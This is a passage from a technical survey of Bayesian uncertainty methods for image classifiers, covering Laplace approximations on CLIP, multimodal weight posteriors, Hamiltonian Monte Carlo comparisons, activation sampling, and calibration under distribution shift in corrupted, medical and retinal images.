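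Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, add a Laplace approximation to the two projection matrices. Their method, BayesVLM, treats both encoders as fixed because they have too many weights for the curvature calculation. The usual Bayesian formula assumes that training examples are independent, but CLIP's aren't, because its loss compares each image with all the captions in a batch. Baumann and colleagues therefore build one model for the images with the captions held fixed and another for the captions with the images held fixed. They estimate the Kronecker factors from 327,000 image-caption pairs and use a fitted multiplier to account for the much larger original training set.

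An image with features φ then has a Gaussian vector in the shared space with covariance (φᵀA⁻¹φ)B⁻¹, where A and B are the two Kronecker factors after scaling and adding the prior. The covariance depends on the image only through φ, so an unfamiliar image gets the same covariance as a familiar one if the frozen backbone gives both the same features. Experiments are needed to measure how often CLIP gives unfamiliar medical or driving images ordinary features.

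BayesVLM avoids sampling by approximating the average cosine similarity between the image vector g and the caption vector h as

Σ_i μ_g,i μ_h,i / [√Σ_i(μ²_g,i + σ²_g,i) × √Σ_i(μ²_h,i + σ²_h,i)]

If the image and caption vectors both have mean (3, 4) and no variance, their similarity is 25/(5 × 5) = 1. If the image vector's variances add up to 11, the similarity falls to 25/(6 × 5) ≈ 0.83. Uncertainty in the image lowers its similarity to all captions by the same factor, which works like a separate temperature for each image. The method also computes the variance of the similarity and uses it to soften the class probabilities further.

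On OpenCLIP ViT-B-32, an open version of CLIP, BayesVLM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all seven datasets tested. Average ECE was 6.2% for the original model, 3.8% with temperature scaling and 2.3% with BayesVLM. Accuracy hardly changed on most datasets. On negative log-likelihood, temperature scaling was slightly better on three datasets and BayesVLM on four, so BayesVLM's advantage is limited to calibration. The main setting of each method was fitted on ImageNet and then tested on other datasets, which suits a method that can adjust for each image separately.

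Running time rose by less than 5% on the base model and less than 1% on the largest. Test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of the image, needs about 80 times the computation of a single pass and was worse calibrated on every dataset.

A company may keep its training images secret, so Baumann and colleagues also estimated the curvature from a different public collection. ECE fell slightly on five of the seven datasets, but on SUN397, a set of photographs of scenes, it rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, which is worse than the 2.7% from temperature scaling.

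Laplace methods have a further problem with backbones trained on images without labels or captions, because the training loss doesn't define class probabilities and its curvature alone therefore can't provide a posterior over diagnoses. A clinic can train a last layer on its own labeled images and apply the Laplace approximation there, but the resulting variance reflects only how well those labels determine that layer. Gaussian Process Activations don't need labels, but they too can use only the differences between images that the backbone has preserved up to the chosen layer.

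### Methods that replace or bypass the weight posterior

In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) treat the output of each attention block as a Gaussian instead of using a weight posterior. They then train one small network to imitate the whole sequence of blocks. Repeated runs of the small network give different features for the same image, and hence different predictions. The method is meant to preserve the correlations between blocks, which are lost when each block is modelled separately. They propose it for large pretrained models, but their vision transformer had only 7 layers and 6.24 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as ViT-L/32, and the small network had 2.7 million. The tests therefore don't show whether one compact network can imitate a model with hundreds of millions of weights.

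For models that generate free-form answers, *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines two signals. It uses a Gaussian process to turn CLIP's fixed image and text vectors into distributions, whose spread represents ambiguity in the input. It also generates several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. A Bayesian formula, with parameters fitted on held-out data, merges the two signals into one score.

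Zhang and Carlone call the variation between answers epistemic, but all the answers come from the same weights, so the variation doesn't measure uncertainty about the weights. A model that has firmly learned a wrong fact will repeat it in every answer. The score may still predict errors well. However, a classifier with a fixed list of classes has no varied answers to compare.

### The largest models tested

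The next table lists the largest vision model in the experiments for each family.

| Method | Largest vision model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| IVON, training from scratch | ResNet-50, 25.6 million weights | ImageNet |
| IVON, fine-tuning | BEiT-3 large | Questions about images |
| Monte Carlo dropout | BEiT-3 large | Questions about images |
| Deep ensemble | BEiT-3 large, three networks | Questions about images |
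| Score-based inference | ViT-L/32, 305 million weights | Pets, flowers, aircraft, textures |
| Standard variational inference | ViT-L/32, 305 million weights | Pets, flowers, aircraft, textures |
| Posterior over parts of the last two blocks | ViT-Base, 86 million weights | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Laplace approximation on CLIP's projections | OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | Satellite images, choosing images to label |

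IVON has also trained a GPT-2 with 773 million weights and has been used with low-rank adapters, but both have results only for language, which can't replace a vision test. The calibration tests of the Laplace approximation on CLIP used models smaller than ViT-H-14. Baumann and colleagues did use ViT-H-14 to test whether the method reduced overconfident errors on satellite photographs and helped to choose 200 images for further training. Those experiments treated only the projection matrices as uncertain, so they provide no evidence about a posterior over all the weights of a model that size.

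## Posteriors that are not Gaussian

Most of the methods so far approximate the posterior with a single Gaussian, which has one peak, or mode. The true posterior of a neural network has very many modes, often with curved ridges around them. This difference affects a classifier only if the modes give different predictions. It affects activation sampling when the weights contributing to a pre-activation vary together, because its noise can then be far from Gaussian.

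### Where the modes come from

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight setting but not the function the network computes. The usual Gaussian prior gives both settings the same density, so the posterior has equal peaks at both. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in 1,000! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷.

In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) showed this by training 10,000 tiny networks, each with two hidden units. A plot of the two output weights was symmetric, with the main peak appearing twice. They also proved that the weights in a layer have identical distributions when all the modes are taken together. Averaging the weights over the whole posterior would therefore produce a useless network whose hidden units are identical. Practical methods avoid this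 by averaging within one mode.

ReLU units add another symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. With one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, the data determine only the product uv. If the best-fitting product is 1, the settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) fit equally well. Of all such settings, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares and therefore the highest density under the Gaussian prior, so the posterior is a curved ridge that is highest there. Laurent and colleagues found that small networks trained with weight decay never reached the smallest sum of squares, so this freedom to rescale weights remains in practice.

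Heavy tails in a classifier's posterior come from the prior. The probability of the training labels can't exceed 1, so by Bayes' rule the posterior density is never more than a constant times the prior density. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior's far tails therefore fall off at least as fast as the prior's. If the prior has heavier tails, the posterior can have them too, especially for weights that the data hardly constrain.

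### Copies and real alternatives

Reordered copies of a network all give the same class probabilities, so using only one of them does not change the prediction. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) proved this for Gaussian approximations, under conditions that reordering meets, in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*.

But the copies still interfere with variational training. The KL term penalizes a one-mode approximation more than it would penalize a mixture of all the copies. If the copies are well separated, the extra penalty is the logarithm of their number, about 5,900 nats for 1,000 units. This extra penalty disappears when the approximation returns to the prior, where all the copies coincide, so it further biases training toward approximations that ignore the data.

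Kurle and colleagues found a similar effect in a linear model where the data determine only the average of K weights. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, so the posterior has correlations that a diagonal Gaussian can't represent. If the prior variance of the average is 1 and one measurement of it has a noise variance of 0.01, the true posterior variance of the average is about 0.01 for any K. The best diagonal Gaussian gives a variance of 0.50 for 100 weights and 0.99 for 10,000. Ignoring correlations can therefore make a model far too uncertain as well as too confident.

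Some modes of the posterior classify images differently. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and measured how much pairs of networks disagreed on test images. The disagreement hardly varied from pair to pair, and they found no sign that any two networks had learned the same function. A Gaussian around one of these networks misses its disagreement with the others, which is part of the epistemic uncertainty.

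### What long Markov chains found

A Markov chain Monte Carlo method takes random steps through the space of weights, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It doesn't assume a shape for the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density, and gives the particle a new random push before each sample.

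Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, using 512 TPUs. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains and kept 720 samples after discarding an initial period. The total computation equaled more than 60 million ordinary training epochs, so they proposed HMC only as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

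They compared the variation within each chain with the variation across all three. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed the standard test for close agreement between chains. Most individual weights also passed, but some failed badly, so the chains had not explored the same distribution of weights.

A two-dimensional slice of the posterior through three samples from one HMC chain showed three seemingly isolated peaks. An HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so these are probably connected through other dimensions. The posterior then looks more like a few winding regions than a set of separate peaks, and each region contains networks that make different predictions.

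The next table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, using ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the total variation distance between two sets of class probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences), averaged over the images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Distance from HMC's probabilities |
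|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Diagonal Gaussian variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Langevin dynamics with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

The ensemble came closer to HMC than diagonal Gaussian inference did, although the ensemble's inventors called it non-Bayesian. The Langevin methods, which add noise to training steps, came at least as close as the ensemble. All the accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, partly because Izmailov and colleagues trained without augmentation (random crops, flips and other changes to the images).

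Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation because it complicates the definition of the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues had found that Bayesian networks predicted well only with a "cold" posterior, sharpened by raising its density to a power above 1. Izmailov's group did not need this sharpening and traced most of the earlier effect to augmentation. One possible reason is that altered copies of an image provide extra evidence that the standard formula leaves out. Most vision models in use are trained with augmentation, so the HMC results may not describe their posteriors.

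The shape of the prior made little difference to accuracy in a test on film reviews. It was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. These runs used a single chain with 80 samples.

### One mode or ten

Laurent and colleagues measured the benefit of covering several modes by applying each approximation to one trained network and then to ten. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The false-positive columns show how well uncertainty separated CIFAR-100 photographs from images of house numbers at a threshold with 95% recall, with lower values being better.

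| Method | Accuracy, 1 mode | Accuracy, 10 modes | ECE, 1 mode | ECE, 10 modes | False positives, 1 mode | False positives, 10 modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.3% | 75.5% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 23.7% |
| Diagonal Gaussian variational inference | 57.6% | 66.3% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 62.6% | 30.9% |
| SWAG | 66.7% | 68.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Laplace approximation | 70.7% | 75.2% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 40.6% | 20.1% |
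| Deep ensemble | – | 75.9% | – | 2.3% | – | 16.1% |

Using ten modes raised accuracy for every method and improved detection for all but SWAG. The plain ensemble had the best accuracy and detection, so adding a local spread around each of the ten networks didn't help on those measures. Calibration didn't always improve. The Laplace approximation's ECE rose from 1.4% to 7.8%, possibly because averaging networks that disagree lowers the confidence of a model that was already well calibrated.

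Laurent and colleagues also measured each method's distance from a reference posterior, and the distance for deep ensembles was zero. But the reference was itself a very large deep ensemble, made of 1,000 independently trained networks, so this result is weak evidence that ensembles match the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues' comparison with HMC is a fairer test.

### Markov chains since 2021

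Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling with Markov chains is now practical for medium-sized networks. The main change is that newer methods train several networks in the ordinary way and start a chain from each, rather than running one chain through a long search. Sampling then takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long.

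The table shows the vision results that they collected. The score is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

| Network | Images | Score, ordinary training | Score, Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 (deep ensemble) | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights | Imagenette | 0.99 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |

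Sampling improved the predicted probabilities much more than it improved accuracy. On Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, the ensemble and the sampled vision transformer both had an accuracy of 77%. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which might have provided some of the same improvement in the probabilities. The ResNet-18 and transformer results come from a study that Sommer led, so independent replications would be valuable.

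Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can still take up to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary network, even with the passes divided among ten processor cores. They recommend storing all the samples and then compressing them into a smaller set. They also concede that nobody can guarantee the chains have converged in a large network, and they defend sampling on the quality of its predictions instead.

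Work on new samplers often starts with much smaller networks. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a network with 550 parameters and reports a lower average test loss than two other samplers over ten runs, but its loss varied more between runs.

*Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses Laplace approximations to propose network weights and then corrects for the approximations' errors. In one version, each draw gets an importance weight proportional to the true posterior density divided by the approximate density. If all the importance weights are equal, 1,000 draws count as 1,000, but if one draw has half the total weight, they count as about four. In a test with two hidden units, nearly all the draws became useful as the posterior grew more concentrated. This test doesn't show whether the method works with millions of network weights, where small errors in the approximation can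 multiply into very unequal importance weights.

### When non-Gaussian weights still give Gaussian sums

Activation sampling doesn't always need Gaussian weights. For fixed inputs a_i, a pre-activation is a sum of terms a_i w_i. By the central limit theorem, this sum is nearly Gaussian if it has many independent terms with finite variance and no term contributes a large share of the total variance. The formulas for the mean γ and variance δ hold for any independent weights with finite variances, so the program can use them unchanged.

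Excess kurtosis measures one kind of departure from a Gaussian. It is 0 for a Gaussian, negative for a distribution with two equal lumps and positive for one with heavy tails. If term i contributes a share s_i of the variance and has excess kurtosis κ_i, the sum has

excess kurtosis = Σ_i s_i² κ_i

A weight that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. With n equal inputs, each weight contributes 1/n of the sum's variance, and the sum has an excess kurtosis of −2/n. At a width of 768, this is about −0.003, so drawing the sum from a Gaussian makes almost no difference.

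If one input contributes 90% of the variance, the excess kurtosis is about −2 × 0.9² = −1.6, however many other inputs there are. With a total variance of 1, the sum then clusters around two values, near −0.95 and +0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in each cluster. Its mean after ReLU is 0.47, compared with 0.40 for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

With equal weight variances, one input among 768 would have to be about 83 times as large as the others to contribute 90% of the variance. LayerNorm doesn't rule this out, because it divides all of a token's features by the same number. In a 2024 study mainly of language models, Sun and colleagues reported that some vision transformers also have a few activations far larger than the rest.

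If a feature was large throughout training, the data usually determine its weights precisely. Their small variance offsets the large activation, so the feature need not dominate the total variance. The greater risk is a feature that was small in training but becomes large on an unfamiliar image. Its weights may still have a wide posterior, so the Gaussian shortcut can be least accurate on unfamiliar images, where the uncertainty estimate is most needed. A developer can check for this by computing the largest share of the variance, a_i²σ²_ij/δ_j, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

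### When the modes give different activations

The central limit theorem fails when the weights vary together. Suppose a posterior has two equally likely modes, and a unit's pre-activation has mean +3 in one and −3 in the other, with a variance of 1 in each. Over both modes, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 3² = 10.

A Gaussian with that mean and variance gives a mean of 1.26 after ReLU, but the correct value is 1.50. It also puts about 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the true distribution has 2%. A program that uses this Gaussian would often pass along weak signals that almost no plausible network produces.

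A wider layer doesn't solve this. Suppose 768 terms each have a mean of +0.004 in one mode and −0.004 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.036 in both. The modes are so close compared with this spread that each term looks Gaussian, and histograms of individual weights would not reveal the two modes. But all 768 means change sign together, so the sum has a mean of about +3 in one mode and −3 in the other. A diagonal Gaussian fitted to each weight separately gives the sum a mean of 0 and a variance of only 1.01, so its mean after ReLU is 0.40 instead of 1.50.

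Independent draws also combine units from different modes. Suppose one unit detects a lesion's border and another its color, and in a second mode they swap roles. If the program chooses a mode separately for each unit, half of its draws contain two border detectors or two color detectors, and the posterior gives such networks almost no probability.

The error carries over to the next layer. Suppose the two pre-activations are near (+3, −3) in one mode and (−3, +3) in the other, again with a variance of 1. After ReLU, exactly one unit is usually active, and the sum of the two outputs has a mean of 3 and a variance of about 1. If the program chooses each unit's mode independently, the mean is still 3 but the variance is 5.5.

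### Drawing the mode first

For a mixture of diagonal Gaussians, drawing the mode before the activations corrects both errors. The program must choose one mode for the entire pass, according to the mixture probabilities, and sample the activations in every layer using that mode's means and variances. As with a single Gaussian, this is exact in fully connected layers, but in convolutions and transformer layers it loses the correlations between positions if each position gets its own noise. Flipout could handle those correlations, but it would also have to work within one mode at a time because it needs perturbations that are symmetric around zero.

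When the posterior has only a few modes, the program can take a fixed number of draws from each instead of choosing a mode at random for every draw. Suppose two equally likely modes give probabilities of malignancy of 0.9 and 0.1, with little variation within each. If the program chooses a mode at random for each of ten draws, their average has a standard error of 0.13. Taking five draws from each mode removes almost all of that error.

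A common way to build such a mixture is to train several networks and fit a Gaussian around each, as Laurent and colleagues did. For ViT-Base, five sets of means and variances take about 3.4 GB. The mixture usually gives the modes equal probability, although a broad mode may contain much more of the true posterior than a narrow one. If the networks are fine-tuned from one checkpoint, they may also all end near the same mode. Kim fitted a single diagonal Gaussian around the pretrained weights of a model with 305 million weights.

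### Flows and heavy tails

Multiplicative normalizing flows, which Louizos and Welling introduced in 2017, replace the choice among a few modes with a continuous random factor for each input to the layer. The factors z come from a normalizing flow, a series of invertible functions that turn simple Gaussian noise into a more complicated distribution. Given z, the weights are independent Gaussians with means z_i μ_ij and variances σ²_ij. The program therefore draws z once, multiplies the weight means by these factors and samples the activations as before.

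For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weight means 0.5 and −0.25 has a mean pre-activation of 0 when both factors are 1. With factors of 1.4 and 0.6, it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. All the units in the layer share these factors, which also creates correlations between them. But a continuous flow can't separate Gaussian noise into completely isolated modes, so some probability always remains on a thin bridge between them. Training is also harder than with a diagonal Gaussian, because the KL term no longer has a simple formula and needs a further approximation.

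Weights with infinite variance need another rule, since δ is then infinite. For symmetric stable distributions, a weighted sum of independent draws has the same type of distribution as each draw. If weight i has scale c_i, the sum has scale c, where

c^α = Σ_i |a_i|^α c_i^α

The number α sets how heavy the tails are. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian, and below 2 the variance is infinite. At α = 1 it is Cauchy, and the scales of the weighted inputs add directly. For the unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weight scales 0.2 and 0.1, the sum has a scale of 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Activation sampling can draw one Cauchy number with that scale.

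Averaging doesn't reduce Cauchy noise, because the average of 768 independent draws has the same distribution as one draw. A network with Cauchy-distributed weights would occasionally produce extreme activations, however wide it is. A posterior with a Gaussian prior doesn't have tails this heavy, so a stable distribution like the Cauchy makes sense for the posterior only if the prior has equally heavy tails.

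### Three different Gaussian assumptions

Activation sampling needs only a layer's pre-activations to be Gaussian, or nearly so, once the layer's inputs are fixed. The weights and outputs need not be Gaussian.

*Liberty or Depth* notes that several Gaussian layers in a row generally don't give a Gaussian result. In the simplest case, the output is the product of two weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This product has an excess kurtosis of 6, so its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. Activation sampling reproduces these heavy tails because it samples one layer after another, while variance propagation loses them.

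The outputs of a real classifier can be far from Gaussian. For some CIFAR-10 images, Izmailov and colleagues' HMC samples alternated between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and near 0. A single Gaussian for each logit would put many draws between these two extremes.

The table applies the three assumptions to fully connected layers.

| Weights | Gaussian weights? | Gaussian pre-activations for fixed inputs? | Gaussian outputs? | Activation sampling |
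|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians | Yes | Yes | Generally not | Exact |
| Independent ±1 weights, 768 similar inputs | No | Nearly | Generally not | Nearly exact |
| Independent ±1 weights, one dominant input | No | No | Generally not | Inaccurate |
| Two modes that give different activations | No | No | Generally not | Exact after drawing the mode, if each mode is a diagonal Gaussian |

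The outputs of very wide networks are a partial exception. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) summarizes proofs that, under the usual priors, the outputs become jointly Gaussian as the width grows without limit. For regression with Gaussian noise, this remains true after conditioning on the training data. So the function can have a Gaussian posterior even though the weights still have all their reordered copies.

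### Does depth make up for a simple posterior?

*Liberty or Depth*, by Farquhar, Smith and Gal, argues that deep networks don't need complicated weight posteriors because the layers create complicated distributions by themselves. Suppose two outputs are a₁bx and a₂bx, where x is the input and a₁, a₂ and b are independent weights. The effective weights a₁b and a₂b are correlated because they share b. If a₁ and a₂ have means of 2 and 3 and b has a variance of 0.1, their covariance is 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6.

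The paper proves that in a linear network, three layers with independent weights can create correlations between any two entries of the combined weight matrix. The three layers can also reproduce the correlations of a Kronecker-factored Gaussian exactly. For networks with activation functions, the paper proves a weaker version of the result that holds near a given input.

For a direct test, Farquhar and colleagues ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two crescents of points. They fitted a diagonal Gaussian and a full-covariance Gaussian to samples from one mode. The diagonal fit was much worse than the full-covariance fit in shallow networks, but the difference almost disappeared as they added layers. They deliberately sampled only one mode, and the test measured the harm from ignoring correlations, not from assuming a Gaussian.

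Their evidence from ImageNet is less convincing. They compared published results for SWAG with and without its correlation term and judged the two versions similar. On DenseNet-161, both had 78.6% accuracy, but including the correlations reduced ECE from 0.046 to 0.020. On ResNet-152, ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.028. The correlations did little for accuracy but halved the calibration error, a substantial difference for a system that relies on its confidence values.

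*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* explains why correlations matter in shallow networks. With one hidden ReLU layer and fixed incoming weights, each unit's contribution to the output variance is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other. If the outgoing weights are independent, these contributions add up to a bowl-shaped curve, which can't have a peak between two groups of training data. Correlated weights add negative terms that can cancel the variance near the data and leave it high between the two groups.

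A deeper network can represent such a peak, but training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their general proof may require very wide layers and very small weight variances. The variational objective penalizes such small variances. With a Gaussian prior, reducing one weight's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 adds about 4.6 nats to the KL term. The objective can therefore favor a posterior that fits the uncertainty badly even when a suitable one exists.

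Coker and colleagues made this objection precise for networks of any depth with odd activation functions, such as tanh, where flipping the input's sign flips the output's. As the layers widen, the best diagonal Gaussian's predictions approach the prior's. The KL term of the best solution stays below a limit that doesn't depend on width. With M units per layer, a KL term within that limit can move the average prediction from the prior's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√M.

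The bound is loose at ordinary widths. For one hidden layer, a KL divergence of 50 nats and typical inputs, it allows the average prediction to differ from the prior's by up to 1.5 with 1,000 units and 0.15 with 100,000. The measured difference was smaller in a regression problem with two training points at −1 and +1, where the average predictions of networks with more than 1,000 units stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's.

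The theorem doesn't hold for ReLU, and Coker and colleagues give a counterexample. GELU, the usual activation function in vision transformers, isn't odd either, so the theorem doesn't show that a wide vision transformer would ignore its data. However, Coker and colleagues found that ReLU networks can also underfit.

Depth might also fail to make up for missing modes. Izmailov and colleagues' network had 20 layers, well beyond the depth at which Farquhar and colleagues expected correlations to stop mattering. Even at that depth, diagonal Gaussian inference was further from HMC than an ensemble was, at a distance of 0.136 compared with 0.115. The gap could come from missing modes, imperfect training, or both.

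## Performance on shifted, medical and driving images

Most of the comparisons so far used test images from the same source as the training images. Deployed classifiers also receive blurred photographs, scans from new machines and images of objects outside their known classes. Such differences between the training images and those received in use are called distribution shift. A classifier can still label a shifted image correctly if it belongs to a known class, and its confidence should fall as much as its accuracy does. Any label is wrong for an image outside the known classes, so preventing harm depends on a high uncertainty score.

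### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then damaged the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The sampling methods averaged 128 draws per image, and the ensemble had ten networks. The table gives the median over the 80 combinations of damage type and strength; lower is better.

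| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier score | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, Brier score | ImageNet, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |
| Diagonal Gaussian variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – |
| The same, last layer only | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 |
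| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score on both datasets, and its advantage grew as the corruption became more severe. On the worst quarter of the ImageNet corruptions, ECE was at least 0.129 with temperature scaling and at least 0.053 with the ensemble. To test whether the ensemble did better only because it had more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, but calibration under medium and strong corruption didn't improve. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

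Variational inference gave mixed results. On MNIST, it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score on digits that were strongly rotated or moved far sideways. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than dropout and the ensemble. To train it there at all, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalization and make only one layer per residual branch uncertain, so its network differed from the other methods' as well as its posterior. They left it out of the ImageNet comparison because they couldn't get it to work well with the optimizers available in 2019. IVON has since made such training practical for networks of this size.

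### Good calibration with poor separation

On ImageNet, dropout cut the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043 but had a worse Brier score than the plain network. A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows how this can happen:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

The uncertainty term depends only on how common each class is, so it is the same for every method. Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Resolution measures how much the outcomes differ between groups of images that received different predictions. A method that pulls all its predictions toward the middle can lose more in resolution than it gains in reliability. Dropout probably did this on ImageNet, but ECE doesn't match the reliability term exactly because it covers only the top class.

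A newer model shows the same trade-off when only a few weight draws are averaged. Wieczorek and colleagues tested the base version of BEiT-3 on questions about ordinary photographs. Averaging two draws reduced ECE from 3.83% for the mean network to 2.53%. But the AURC, multiplied by 100, rose from 7.67 to 7.94, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration in an overconfident model, but the noise from using only two draws also disturbs the ranking of images by confidence.

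Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting errors. A score based on the epistemic term might flag a photograph of a coffee cup but miss most of the errors on real lesions, if those errors come from ambiguous images on which the sampled networks agree. Total entropy would flag the ambiguous lesions, but it couldn't distinguish them from unfamiliar images like the coffee cup.

High entropy on unfamiliar images isn't enough to identify them either. When Ovadia and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods, but the same temperature also raises the entropy of familiar images. An entropy threshold works only if entropy rises more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

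### When recalibration backfires

Temperature scaling corrects the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the images used to fit it. Suppose a model classifies 86% of its familiar images correctly with an average confidence of 77%. A suitable temperature raises the average confidence to 86%. On foggy images, accuracy might fall to 60%, the original confidence to 58% and the corrected confidence to 69%, so the correction would widen the gap from 2 points to 9.

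Hekler and colleagues tested six ImageNet models on 97 shifted versions of the dataset, 95 of them with artificial damage. The newer models started out underconfident. As the damage grew, their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which reduced the underconfidence and lowered their ECE. The older models started out overconfident, so the same change raised their ECE.

Recalibration removed the newer models' margin of safety. For ConvNeXt on ordinary ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, a recent transformer, it raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of image damage and by 0.034 at the fifth. More flexible corrections also worsened calibration at those levels. A low ECE on ordinary photographs after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be well calibrated in fog.

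The two versions with natural shifts gave similar results. One contains new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, and the other photographs that an older ResNet-50 misclassified. On the new photographs, the recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

This robustness did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of damage, including black corners and written characters, which occur in clinical images. ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt, although ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four on damaged images. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs rather than from the architecture.

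### Retinal scans from another country

Artificial image damage is easy to control, but a new hospital changes the patients, the cameras and the share of sick people all at once. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested this kind of change with photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 images from the United States to detect cases that an eye specialist should see, then tested them on 42,670 other American images and on 2,929 images taken with different equipment in India.

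Each network used five draws per image, and each ensemble had three members. The variational networks had diagonal Gaussian posteriors and were trained with flipout. Band and colleagues chose all the settings on American images, as a developer without images from the new hospital would have to.

To simulate referral, they removed the images with the highest predictive entropy and scored the rest. Their main score was the AUROC, which they call AUC. Here it measures how well the predicted probability of disease separates diseased eyes from healthy ones. All figures in the table are percentages.

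| Method | AUC, US, no referral | AUC, US, 70% referred | AUC, India, no referral | AUC, India, 70% referred | Accuracy, India, no referral | Accuracy, India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| Variational inference | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.7 |
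| Ensemble of variational networks | 85.4 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 94.2 | 87.0 | 94.0 |

Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones. Nearly all also met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for sensitivity and specificity on the Indian images, while only the dropout networks met it on the American ones. A hospital looking only at these figures would have concluded that the networks transferred well.

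Referring the most uncertain 70% of the American images raised the AUC of every method, but doing the same with the Indian images lowered the plain network's AUC from 92.2% to 55.4%, close to chance. Referring images at random would on average have left it at 92.2%. The network must therefore have been badly wrong on many of the images on which it was most certain.

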